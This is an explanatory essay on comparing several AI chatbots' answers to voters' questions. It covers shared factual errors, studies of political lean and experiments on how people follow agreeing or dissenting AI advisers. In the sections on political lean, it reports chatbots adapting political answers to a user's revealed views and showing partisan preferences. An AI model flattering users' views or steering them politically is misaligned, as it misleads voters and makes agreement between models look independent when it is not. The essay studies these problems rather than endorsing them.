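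The hardest Colombian questions included one with the self-contradictory option "thirty percent (10%)". Others required a document that the models did not have, or a court ruling issued after their training. Voters' questions can also depend on information that the models lack. A county may publish its polling hours in a notice that no model has read, or a legislature may change a deadline after the models' training ends. Several models could then confidently repeat the old hours or deadline.

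Designers might do better to choose models by how they fail than by who made them. Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict models' shared errors from ordinary text. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well a program could compress two models' answers together, since texts with common patterns compress better as a pair. They removed the effect of how often each character appeared, then compared the scores with the models' shared errors on ten separate benchmarks.

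Pairs of models with less similar writing patterns shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and for differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was weak (−0.22), but the excess of shared errors above chance fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. When pairs were sorted by how much their answers differed in meaning, the excess barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139. Two chatbots whose answers to a voter about the wage measure differ in meaning may therefore still make the same factual mistakes. Tieman and Markou did not test whether panels chosen by their method give better answers.

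Giving models different evidence may also reduce shared errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) built three classifiers from the same AI model to identify speakers in city council meetings, but gave each one different inputs. The classifiers' majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. An election display could likewise have one model consult the state's website and another consult the county's.

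### When disagreement reveals an error

A second model can still help when the first is consistently wrong, even if the two models' errors are correlated. In the main experiment of *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions repeatedly. In 77% of cases, it gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs. That answer was wrong in 48% of those consistent cases.

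Researchers at MIT and other institutions looked for a signal that could detect such errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, they tested their combined uncertainty score on five small models and ten tasks. They used ten answers per question, whether the answers came from one model or five.

Disagreement between models was most useful when a model seemed most confident. In the 5% of cases where a model's answers varied least, its wrong answers differed from the other models' answers more than its right ones did. In *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, lead author Kimia Hamidieh told MIT News that using models from different companies worked better than more complex approaches. This is compatible with Kohli's results, since another company's model can share many of the first model's errors and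 still help reveal some of the others.

The researchers also tested the method with two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one; chance would give 50%. Adding disagreement between models to the score raised the figure from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o, but only from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is too weak to support a reliable warning on individual answers.

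*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models solve each problem once and chose the candidate answer that matched their most common result. On AIME, a mathematics competition, this beat single-model methods by up to 20 percentage points. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes rarely reach the same wrong number. On a yes/no question, models that make different mistakes can still agree on the wrong answer, because there is only one.

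A registration deadline falls somewhere in between. A model could give many wrong dates, but a few are especially likely, such as the deadline from the last election or the mail deadline when the user asked about registering in person. Disagreement among models would expose unusual errors more readily than these common ones.

### From test questions to election questions

If two chatbots give different dates for the same state's online registration deadline, at least one must be wrong, however the models were built. If they give the same date, they may both be right or both have made the same mistake, and a user cannot tell which from the answers alone.

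In Kohli's results, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. A flag for any disagreement would have covered about 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but it would have appeared on 68% of the items. Unanimous answers were more reliable than majority answers overall, which were wrong 28% of the time, but far less reliable than they would have been if the models were independent. This matters if users tend to go along with a unanimous panel.

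None of these studies measured correlated errors on a broad set of election questions. The closest example is a Colombian question about the composition of Congress, which all 15 models got wrong. The correct option was a version of "none of the above", but the models tended to choose something more specific. A voter typing a question into a chatbot would not give it that kind of option.

Other differences could make the test results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Researchers often choose difficult or ambiguous questions, while a registration deadline is usually easy to look up. Chatbots that search the web can make up for outdated training data, but they can also copy the same outdated page. Models have more ways to be wrong in free-form answers, so they may make the same mistake less often but also be less accurate. In the Colombian study, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness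 in free text, though that score measures overlap with an expert's answer, not the percentage of answers that were right.

The missing numbers could greatly change how useful a comparison is. At the error rates in the IFPG audit, Claude and ChatGPT would both be wrong on about 3% of voting questions if their errors were independent, but on about 9% with Kohli's average correlation of 0.39. If those wrong answers matched 60% of the time, as on Helm, the two models would give the same wrong answer to about 5% of all questions, and the voter would get no warning. A voter who compared the two and found the right answer whenever they differed would still halve the 10% error rate of ChatGPT alone. These figures come from different tasks and models, so they illustrate the scale of the effect rather than forecast it.

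The same reasoning applies to only part of the wage measure. Models can share an error about its legal effect or about how many workers earn less than $17. A shared recommendation to vote yes cannot be scored as a factual error, and may reflect a common political lean. For the factual questions, election auditors could replace the borrowed numbers by reporting how often each pair of chatbots failed on the same question and how often they gave the same wrong answer.

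## How similar the models' political answers are

If five chatbots all favour a yes vote on a minimum-wage ballot measure, voters can't check on an official website whether the chatbots are right. The chatbots may agree because the evidence supports a yes vote or because they share a political lean. Researchers have measured this lean with quizzes, open-ended answers, voter ratings and simulated users, and these methods often give different results for the same chatbot.

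### Measuring political lean

*Forced-choice questionnaires* make a model take a political quiz written for people. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots the 62-statement Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz. They collected three responses to each question and used the most common one. If a chatbot refused to choose, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

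Quizzes place models on the same scale as people and make it easy to compare years. The main objection is that a forced choice can create a position the model would not otherwise take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and sometimes picked an option while stating that the choice was arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted. A quiz score counts that choice as an opinion. The format can also change the result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study by Joel Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Forced-choice results are still relevant to voters who press a chatbot for a one-word answer.

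*Scoring free answers* comes closer to what most users read. Schaul (2026) tested six models for The Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The Post turned personalization off, asked more than two dozen political questions and requested 30-word answers. Journalists then marked each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or mixed, according to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026). A 30-word answer has little room for a second side, which a longer answer from the same model might include.

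In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) analysed longer answers and many more of them. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, they combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as essays and social media posts, and gave six models 24,717 prompts each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified every response on a five-step scale from only arguments in favour to only arguments against. Two human coders had not finished checking its labels, so the results depend on one AI grader.

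*Ratings by ordinary people* measure the slant that users perceive. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Researchers can use such ratings to compare how Democrats and Republicans see the same text, but the ratings do not measure accuracy. Hall acknowledges that people may see a factually correct answer as biased.

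*Audits with simulated users* test whether a chatbot treats people differently. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the simulated user first revealed a randomly assigned view on the topic, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Because the scripts were otherwise identical, differences between the answers show the effect of what the user revealed. This control limited the study to five topics, one language and one style of conversation. Two of the tested models also graded the answers, though the main results held whichever grader Timoneda used.

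### Where the answers converge

American tests mostly find that chatbots lean left. In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a left slant in the models of seven. The perceived slant was weakest in Google's models and four times as strong in OpenAI's.

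The Post's test in June 2026 had a similar result. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the company Gab markets to conservatives, gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya had chosen conservative options almost every time in the Brookings quizzes, so a model can apparently pick conservative answers from a list and still write left-leaning ones.

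In Sweden, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. Bruinsma and colleagues scored each model's support for 107 proposals from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour), then compared how the models ordered them. For each of these four, the average correlation with the other models was between 0.79 and 0.82.

All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. This is weak evidence of a lean, because none of the differences in distance between parties remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also coded every party position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so even a model that wrote neutral text on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The six models were within that range, at 1.45 to 1.52 points from the Social Democrats. They may be closest to that party partly because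 it takes milder positions.

Models can show a political preference when asked more directly. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favour certain Danish parties when asked whom to vote for.

### Two-sided answers and refusals

The differences between models change with the task. ChatGPT's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test but the most balanced in Sweden, where at least half of its texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. The two results do not contradict each other, because the versions, languages, answer lengths and graders all differed, but a designer could not label ChatGPT "left-leaning" or "balanced" and expect the label to hold for every question.

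Gemini's reputation for neutrality has more support. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post, and Gemini was the only chatbot in the Brookings test that consistently refused to answer. In a later round of ratings, described in Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* for Free Systems, people saw a noticeable left slant in every major model except Gemini. But in the Swedish writing tasks, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave only supporting arguments on 27 proposals.

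Researchers also define refusal differently. In the Swedish study, the models refused only 0.9% of requests. In Timoneda's audit, five of the six systems refused at least three quarters of the questions about abortion. Part of the gap exists because Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either. The Post's journalists would have marked the same answer as mixed. For the wage measure, a comparison display has to choose a label whenever a model only lists the effects on workers and employers. "Refused" would suggest that the model gave the voter nothing, while "neutral" would suggest that it had weighed the two sides and found them equal.

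### Why the tests disagree about Grok

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, has promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Researchers have nevertheless placed it at both ends of the range:

| Test | Date | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by Americans, first round | Reported May 2025 | xAI's models second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Ratings by Americans, later round | Late summer 2025 | Most left-leaning major model |
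| Brookings, Political Compass | 2025 | Clear move to the right since earlier testing |
| Brookings, Pew quiz | 2025 | "Establishment liberal" |
| Forum AI | May 2026 | Biased answers mostly leaned right |
| Washington Post | June 2026 | More right-leaning answers than other models, but still more left-leaning than right-leaning |
| Timoneda | July 2026 | Conservative on abortion when it took a position |
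| Bruinsma and colleagues | July–August 2026 | More conservative than the others on several migration, crime and gender proposals |

The Forum AI result, that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, comes from the Nigerian news site News Times. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes Grok's mixed result in the Post's test.

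Grok has changed over time, which explains some of the disagreement. Brookings cites a New York Times comparison in which Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved right between May and July 2025. But a change of version cannot explain why one Brookings quiz showed Grok moving clearly to the right while the other placed it on the left. The quizzes ask about different issues, and a model can be conservative on some and liberal on others.

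The Swedish results fit this explanation. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It also wrote against a third legal gender (−0.46), which the others tended to support (+0.83). Across all 107 proposals, though, Grok was almost exactly as far from the centre-left Social Democrats as from the centre-right Moderates. A test with many migration questions would make Grok look more conservative than the full set does.

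How researchers count refusals can also hide a change. Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July, on a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). With every refusal scored as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, which suggests little change. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3's answers to liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, while it still adapted to conservative users.

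Grok looks even more partisan when it has to choose between candidates. In the test of nearly 500 US races described earlier, it picked the Republican 92% of the time. Grok's general reputation is therefore a poor guide for a display about the wage measure, and a designer would need to test the current version on questions about wages.

### Strong positions behind a moderate average

Other models also combine liberal and conservative positions. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 31 models to respond as a US voter, a member of Congress and a Supreme Court justice. Compared with legislators, the models looked moderate on ordinary partisan issues. But when the researchers separated the voter questions by topic, they found strong positions that partly cancelled each other out. Mistral Nemo,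 for example, was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and policing.

The format may exaggerate these positions. The models could answer the voter questions only with "support" or "oppose" (or "agree" and "disagree"), so a model with a mild preference would have to give the same answer as one with a strong preference. The researchers scored a conservative answer as +1 and a liberal one as −1, and measured inconsistency as the variance of the scores. A model that splits its answers evenly between the two sides has an average of 0 and the maximum variance of 1, whether its views are mild or extreme. The results are good evidence that models take different sides on different issues, but weaker evidence that their views are extreme.

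A model's position on a single issue matters because voters usually ask about one issue at a time. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Aldahoul and colleagues had some participants discuss a policy with a model chosen for its strong position on it. Talking to the model made people 5 percentage points more likely to express the model's position, even though most of them had asked only for information.

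Balancing a panel's average lean is therefore the wrong approach for a comparison display. Five models with moderate averages could all favour raising the minimum wage. Two models with the same average could disagree about both the minimum wage and policing, with one further left on the first issue and the other further left on the second.

### How a shared lean becomes false consensus

Suppose five models say the likely job losses from the wage measure are small, and the voter wants to know whether the research is reassuring. Before asking the models, the voter thinks the research is equally likely to be reassuring or mixed.

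If the models have no shared lean, each might describe the losses as small 90% of the time when the research is reassuring and 50% of the time when it is mixed. All five would then do so 59% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second. Their agreement would raise the odds that the research is reassuring from even to about 19 to 1.

Now suppose the models share a lean towards higher minimum wages, so that all five describe the losses as small 90% of the time when the research is reassuring and 60% of the time when it is mixed. The same agreement then raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1. With or without the shared lean, the screen would show five company names beside the same conclusion. The correlated factual errors discussed earlier also make agreement weaker evidence, but a shared lean can do so without any model making a false statement.

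Answers often lean politically because of what they mention and what they omit. In the ratings study, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated an argument that abolishing the death penalty promotes fairness, without mentioning victims' families or possible deterrence. People saw the answer as left-leaning. Similarly, five answers about the wage measure could all lead with the 300,000 workers who would get a raise and leave out small employers. A comparison display builds its table from the claims in the answers, so it would have no row for employers. Designers could partly fix this by starting with a list of considerations from outside the panel, such as the arguments for and against in an official voter guide, and marking which ones each model omitted.

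The wording of a question can also make models agree. When Bruinsma and colleagues' prompts called a proposal a bad idea, between 97% and 99% of each model's responses argued against it, and when the prompts called it a good idea, between 83% and 93% argued for it. A voter who asks five models why the wage measure is a bad idea will probably get five arguments against it. The voter will learn very little from those arguments about how the models would answer a neutral question.

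Even the study's neutral prompts may have encouraged models to support the proposals. One such prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly against any proposal under neutral wording. Apart from Grok, the models on average supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed.

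### When agreement follows the evidence

Models that agree on a position associated with the left are not necessarily biased, since the evidence may support it. Climate change is the clearest case. In Timoneda's audit, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged at least 9.8 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus, whether the user was strongly sceptical or strongly convinced.

Perceived neutrality cannot distinguish these cases. Hall suspects that a matter-of-fact tone alone may strike people as biased. He also says neutrality went wrong in 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society and Gemini left the answer to the individual.

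For the wage measure, an auditor would do best to start by separating the factual claims from the recommendation. The auditor can then compare the models' estimates of job losses with independent reviews of the research. If the models all report smaller losses than the reviews support, a shared lean is a plausible explanation. If their estimates match the reviews, they probably agree on jobs because of the evidence. The recommendation to vote yes would still depend partly on values, so no study of employment could settle it.

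Another check is to reverse the question. If a model recommends a yes vote on raising the minimum wage, it should recommend a no vote on an otherwise identical measure to block the increase, and its estimate of job losses should stay the same. An auditor can also vary whether the user identifies as a Democrat or a Republican, which should not change the estimate either.

A model with a fixed political lean could pass both of these checks, so its answers still need to be compared with independent evidence. It also helps to include some questions where the evidence is awkward for the left and some where it is awkward for the right, since models that follow the evidence should sometimes disappoint each side.

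### How two voters could see different tables

Timoneda's audit shows how much an answer can depend on the person asking, and the table gives its results for abortion. An average of 10 would mean that a system always favoured legal abortion in all cases. The averages exclude refusals.

| System | Answers refused | Averages for different user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
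| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4, an open model from Google | 100% | No positions |

GPT gave strongly pro-choice answers to strongly liberal users and compromise answers to strongly conservative users. DeepSeek gave liberal answers to most users but firmly anti-abortion answers to strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, compared with about 3% for everyone else. The averages for the systems that mostly refused are less certain because they come from few answers.

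These differences could completely change what a comparison display shows. When users revealed nothing about themselves, GPT took a position in 98% of its answers, Grok in 2% and the other four systems in none. A display that sent only the question would usually show one opinion beside five refusals. If it also sent the earlier conversation, a strongly liberal voter might see GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral take pro-choice positions, while a strongly conservative voter might see DeepSeek and Grok oppose abortion and GPT take a middle position. Each voter could think the models independently supported their views, when the models had adapted their answers to those views.

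All six systems moved towards the user's opinion on a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda takes this as evidence that their restraint on political topics reflects developers' choices, not an inability to adapt.

Models adapt their answers to the user less when the evidence is settled, but some still do. Grok averaged 9.64 on climate change when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. A sceptic's comparison table could therefore show more disagreement about climate science than another voter's table, even though the evidence is the same.

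In the audit, Grok's answers on gun control changed with the views users had expressed on abortion. The other five systems showed no such effect, though all six could estimate a user's general ideology from the conversation. The audit did not cover wages, but a voter who had discussed abortion with Grok could reasonably wonder whether that conversation had affected its answer on the wage measure.

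A designer could give everyone the same starting point by sending each model the question without the conversation history. For the registration deadline, though, the models may need to know the voter's state and how they plan to register. The display could pass on those details and leave out the political remarks.

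## How people decide when AI advisers agree or disagree

Voters can rarely tell false consensus from independent agreement, so if they follow any unanimous panel, a comparison display will make wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones. Researchers have tested how people react to agreement in several experiments, mostly on factual tasks where they could mark the final answers right or wrong.

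### Panels of one, three and five advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a comparison display. Working in Japanese, 348 crowdworkers each made 50 yes/no predictions on one of three questions: whether a person in old US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida reoffended within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again.

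Participants first answered alone. They then read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, one after another, and answered again. To make sure people read the advice, the researchers asked them to pick out the facts each adviser had relied on.

The advisers were decision trees rather than chatbots. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on the same 500 cases, kept those that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right (70%), and had GPT-4o put each tree's reasons into prose. This let them change the number of advisers without changing how accurate each one was.

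Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three, a difference of about one and a half answers out of 50. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers did not lead to significantly higher accuracy than one on any task.

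Tsuchiya and Baba think five advisers failed to help because large panels sometimes split almost evenly and left people unsure. Correlated errors are another possible reason. If the average correlation between the trees' errors was 0.5, three trees would provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and five as much as about 1.7, so the last two would have added very little.

### What one dissent changes

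Agreement among the advisers made people rely on the advice more, but adding advisers did not consistently do so. On the income task with three advisers, participants who began with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three disagreed with them and 60% of the time when one agreed with them.

The table shows how often participants gave up their own first answer for the majority's. The last column is 100% minus the keep rate.

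| Task | Three advisers | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split two to one | 37% | 35% |

Dissent on the panel made participants less likely to follow the majority, by a similar amount whether the majority was right or wrong. Whether the panel agreed or split, participants followed wrong majorities nearly as often as right ones, and sometimes more often. They apparently could not tell from the written reasons which advice was good. Some of these rates are imprecise because a participant may have seen only a few cases in which a unanimous panel was wrong.

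The yes/no format helps to explain the pattern. When a participant disagrees with a two-to-one majority, the dissenting adviser must agree with the participant. A split among the advisers therefore always gives people some support for what they already believed, whether or not it is true.

Trusting split panels less can still be sensible if unanimous panels are right more often, as they were here. Following a unanimous panel left average accuracy unchanged on the income task, where it was already high, and raised it on the other two. After two-to-one advice, accuracy rose on all three tasks.

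Whether the same rule would serve voters depends on how often unanimous chatbots are wrong. Suppose 1,000 voters each ask a panel of chatbots a different yes/no question, 640 of them start with the right answer, and every panel is unanimous. Suppose also that the panels are wrong 9.1% of the time, as the nine models in Kohli's test were when they all agreed, and that the panels' mistakes are unrelated to the voters'. If the voters switched answers at the same rates as people in the income task, about 295 would move from wrong to right and 46 from right to wrong, leaving 889 with the right answer.

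Now suppose all 1,000 ask the same question, and the models share a mistake on it. About 506 of the 640 would abandon the right answer, leaving 134 who still have it. Although the same habit would help voters across many questions, it would do a lot of damage on a single question like this, such as whether a state allows registration on Election Day.

### Near-even splits

In the groups with five advisers, people's accuracy rose on every task after a four-to-one split but did not rise on any task after a three-to-two split. On the income task, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the correct majority answer 99% of the time when the advisers were unanimous, 80% when they split four to one, and 31% when they split three to two.

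A single dissent among five advisers sometimes made people less accurate. On the reoffending task, when the majority was right, the share of participants who switched to its answer fell from 68% after unanimous advice to 35% after four-to-one advice. When the majority was wrong, the share who kept their own answer went from 58% to 50%, not a significant change. Participants who initially disagreed with the majority ended with the right answer 67% of the time after unanimous advice and 37% of the time after four-to-one advice.

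Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the poor results of three-to-two splits to confusion and too much information. Some evidence fits this explanation. On the income task, participants' confidence in their answers fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6 after such splits, and some participants wrote that disagreement had confused them. But participants also rated at the end how much the AI had confused them, and the income-task averages were almost identical for one, three and five advisers (2.40, 2.41 and 2.43). Those ratings covered all 50 cases, so they might not reflect confusion about the cases with the closest splits.

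People may also have gained little from three-to-two splits because they contain little information. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time and a four-to-one majority 92.7% of the time. A three-to-two majority is right only 70% of the time, because two advisers on each side cancel out and leave the equivalent of one. Keeping one's own answer in that case may be reasonable.

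By the same arithmetic, a two-to-one majority is much weaker evidence than a four-to-one majority, and participants' confidence followed this pattern. One dissent among three advisers lowered confidence on all three tasks, but one among five did not. Showing the count would let users respond to this difference, which a display stating only "the models disagree" would hide. The count would still exaggerate the evidence if the models' errors were correlated.

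### Several answers from one model

Researchers have found a similar reaction when the conflicting answers come from one chatbot. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages by an AI assistant, and then answered questions about the topic. ChatGPT wrote the passages, with some editing, and they named either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany (incorrect).

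Almost all participants who saw a single passage, or several that agreed, followed the answer they read. Among those who started with a wrong answer and read the right one, 36 of 38 (95%) adopted it, and among those who started with the right answer and read the wrong one, 18 of 19 (95%) switched to it.

Among people who saw three passages split two to one, 27 of 38 (71%) switched to the majority answer when it was right, and 11 of 16 (69%) did when it was wrong. The numbers are small, and everyone answered the same question, but disagreement again reduced reliance on right and wrong answers about equally.

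Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about disagreement because they also measured comprehension (the share of questions about the topic that participants got right). Average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. After adjusting for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, they found that conflicting passages raised comprehension by 0.13 standard deviations and lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability by 0.16. The comprehension gain was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

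The participants' comments suggest why a third passage may have weakened the effect. Two conflicting passages leave a reader without a majority, and one participant who saw two said that the different answers "made me think more about what the text was saying". With three, a reader can choose the answer that appears most often. Another participant felt confident in the wrong answer "because Germany came out twice". Others chose the passage that seemed more fluent or that fitted what they already believed.

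People were also less likely to name the right country if they saw a wrong passage first. A display that always put the same company's model first could therefore give that model's mistakes extra influence.

Showing people more answers can also make them too sceptical. Lee and colleagues resampled their data to simulate models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. People who read three passages rated the AI's ability lower than people who read one, even at the highest accuracies. Users who see several answers might therefore ignore a very good model because its answers occasionally conflict.

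In a much smaller study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at a university one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. The number of answers had no significant effect on participants' ratings of trust, mental workload or how human the system seemed. With so few participants, the study could have missed all but large effects.

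In the interviews, several participants treated getting the same answer repeatedly as proof that it was correct. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google", and another guessed that the model must be drawing on a reliable source. This inference is unsafe because a model can be consistently wrong.

Participants were more open to disagreement when the question asked for advice, in this case about work-life balance. One of the four people who received that question said more answers increased their trust because they could always find something they approved of. That may be harmless for advice about work, but for a ballot measure it could help voters find support for the side they already favour.

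### Giving people something to judge

People who see only that two advisers disagree have little basis for choosing between them. A dissenting argument might help them judge the answers on their merits. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) tested this in *Dissenting Explanations* with 178 people, who had to decide whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. An AI model gave a prediction for every review and was wrong on eight.

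One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second group also saw the words in the review that supported it. A third group saw the prediction, those words, and a second model's opposing prediction with the words that supported it. A fourth group saw evidence for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw a single explanation. They also accepted fewer than the fourth group, who had seen evidence on both sides from one model, so more information alone does not explain the effect. An opposing conclusion from a separate model seems to influence people more than caveats from the first model, which supports displaying the models' answers separately.

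Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduced overreliance without reducing accuracy, since accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But this means accuracy did not significantly improve either. If it stayed exactly the same, people must have rejected one more right prediction for every additional wrong one they rejected. The result is therefore compatible with people simply trusting the first model less.

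The researchers also chose only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so participants in the dissent group never saw the models agree. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a display in which the models disagree on only a few answers.

Tsuchiya and Baba mention other research on how a second opinion changes people's reliance on a recommendation they have already seen, including *Does More Advice Help?* by Lu, Wang and Yin (2024). They note that this research does not directly address pressure to conform.

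People can also take a contradiction inside a single answer as a warning, but they don't always do so. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes/no questions with answers from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Three of the 12 explanations the researchers had prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half.

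People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed with 69.7% when it contradicted itself. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the questions that produced them may have differed in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions would also have made people reject right answers.

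Links to sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The rise was not statistically significant on its own, but the links' effect on agreement differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

The links in this experiment led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of a chatbot's citations, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. If models give different registration deadlines, a display could put a link to the state's election page directly beside the conflicting dates so that users could settle the disagreement.

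### Believing the majority and giving in to it

People can follow a majority because they think it knows more than they do, which psychologists call *informational conformity*. They can also follow it to fit in or avoid disapproval, which is *normative conformity*. In Solomon Asch's experiments, published in 1956, people judged the length of lines after hearing everyone else in the group give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group in 37% of the trials on average, even though the right answer was easy to see.

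The difference matters when designing a display. A voter might follow five chatbots because five seem better informed than one. That voter might reconsider after learning that the models share data and make the same mistakes. The same information would be less useful to a voter who feels uncomfortable being alone in disagreeing with all five.

Tsuchiya and Baba found hints of both kinds of conformity. One participant wrote that after repeated disagreement "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another wrote that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring". Others said they changed their answers by deliberately taking a majority vote, which need not involve social influence.

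The evidence that people felt social pressure is weak. Average ratings of pressure stayed below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every group. The main study tested 18 correlations between switching and either felt pressure or the AI's perceived intelligence. Three were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance.

Making the advisers seem more human did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance compared with plain AI advisers. Of the 348 participants, 88 saw panels of three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. On the income task, though, people who felt more pressure from the human-like panel also switched more often, and one complained that an adviser named William "felt a bit pushy".

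Social pressure may matter more when a question has no correct answer. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. The content of the discussion was the same regardless of how many agents took part, so a larger group could not persuade people by offering more arguments.

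Several AI agents changed participants' opinions more than a single agent did. When the agents opposed participants, participants moved further towards the agents' position, and when the agents agreed with them, their views became more extreme. Participants felt more pressure to conform to a group, and some wanted to belong to it. Younger participants were more susceptible.

Five agents did not shift people's opinions more than three did. With five, more people rejected the arguments and moved further away from the agents' position. An average change in opinion could therefore hide two opposite reactions, with some people giving in to the group and others resisting it.

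These results suggest a different risk for the minimum-wage measure than for the registration deadline. If five models all recommend a yes vote, some voters may be swayed by the number of models, even though the fifth repeats the arguments of the first. Others may become more determined to vote no. Designers could avoid presenting the models as a crowd by listing each argument once, without saying how many models made it. Voters would lose a sign of how reliable a factual claim is, but the number of models that agree is not evidence for a judgement about values.

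### How far the results apply to voters

None of these experiments involved a candidate, a ballot measure or a voting rule. Song and colleagues came closest by using social issues, but they designed their agents to argue for one side, while a chatbot asked about a ballot measure often lists considerations on both sides.

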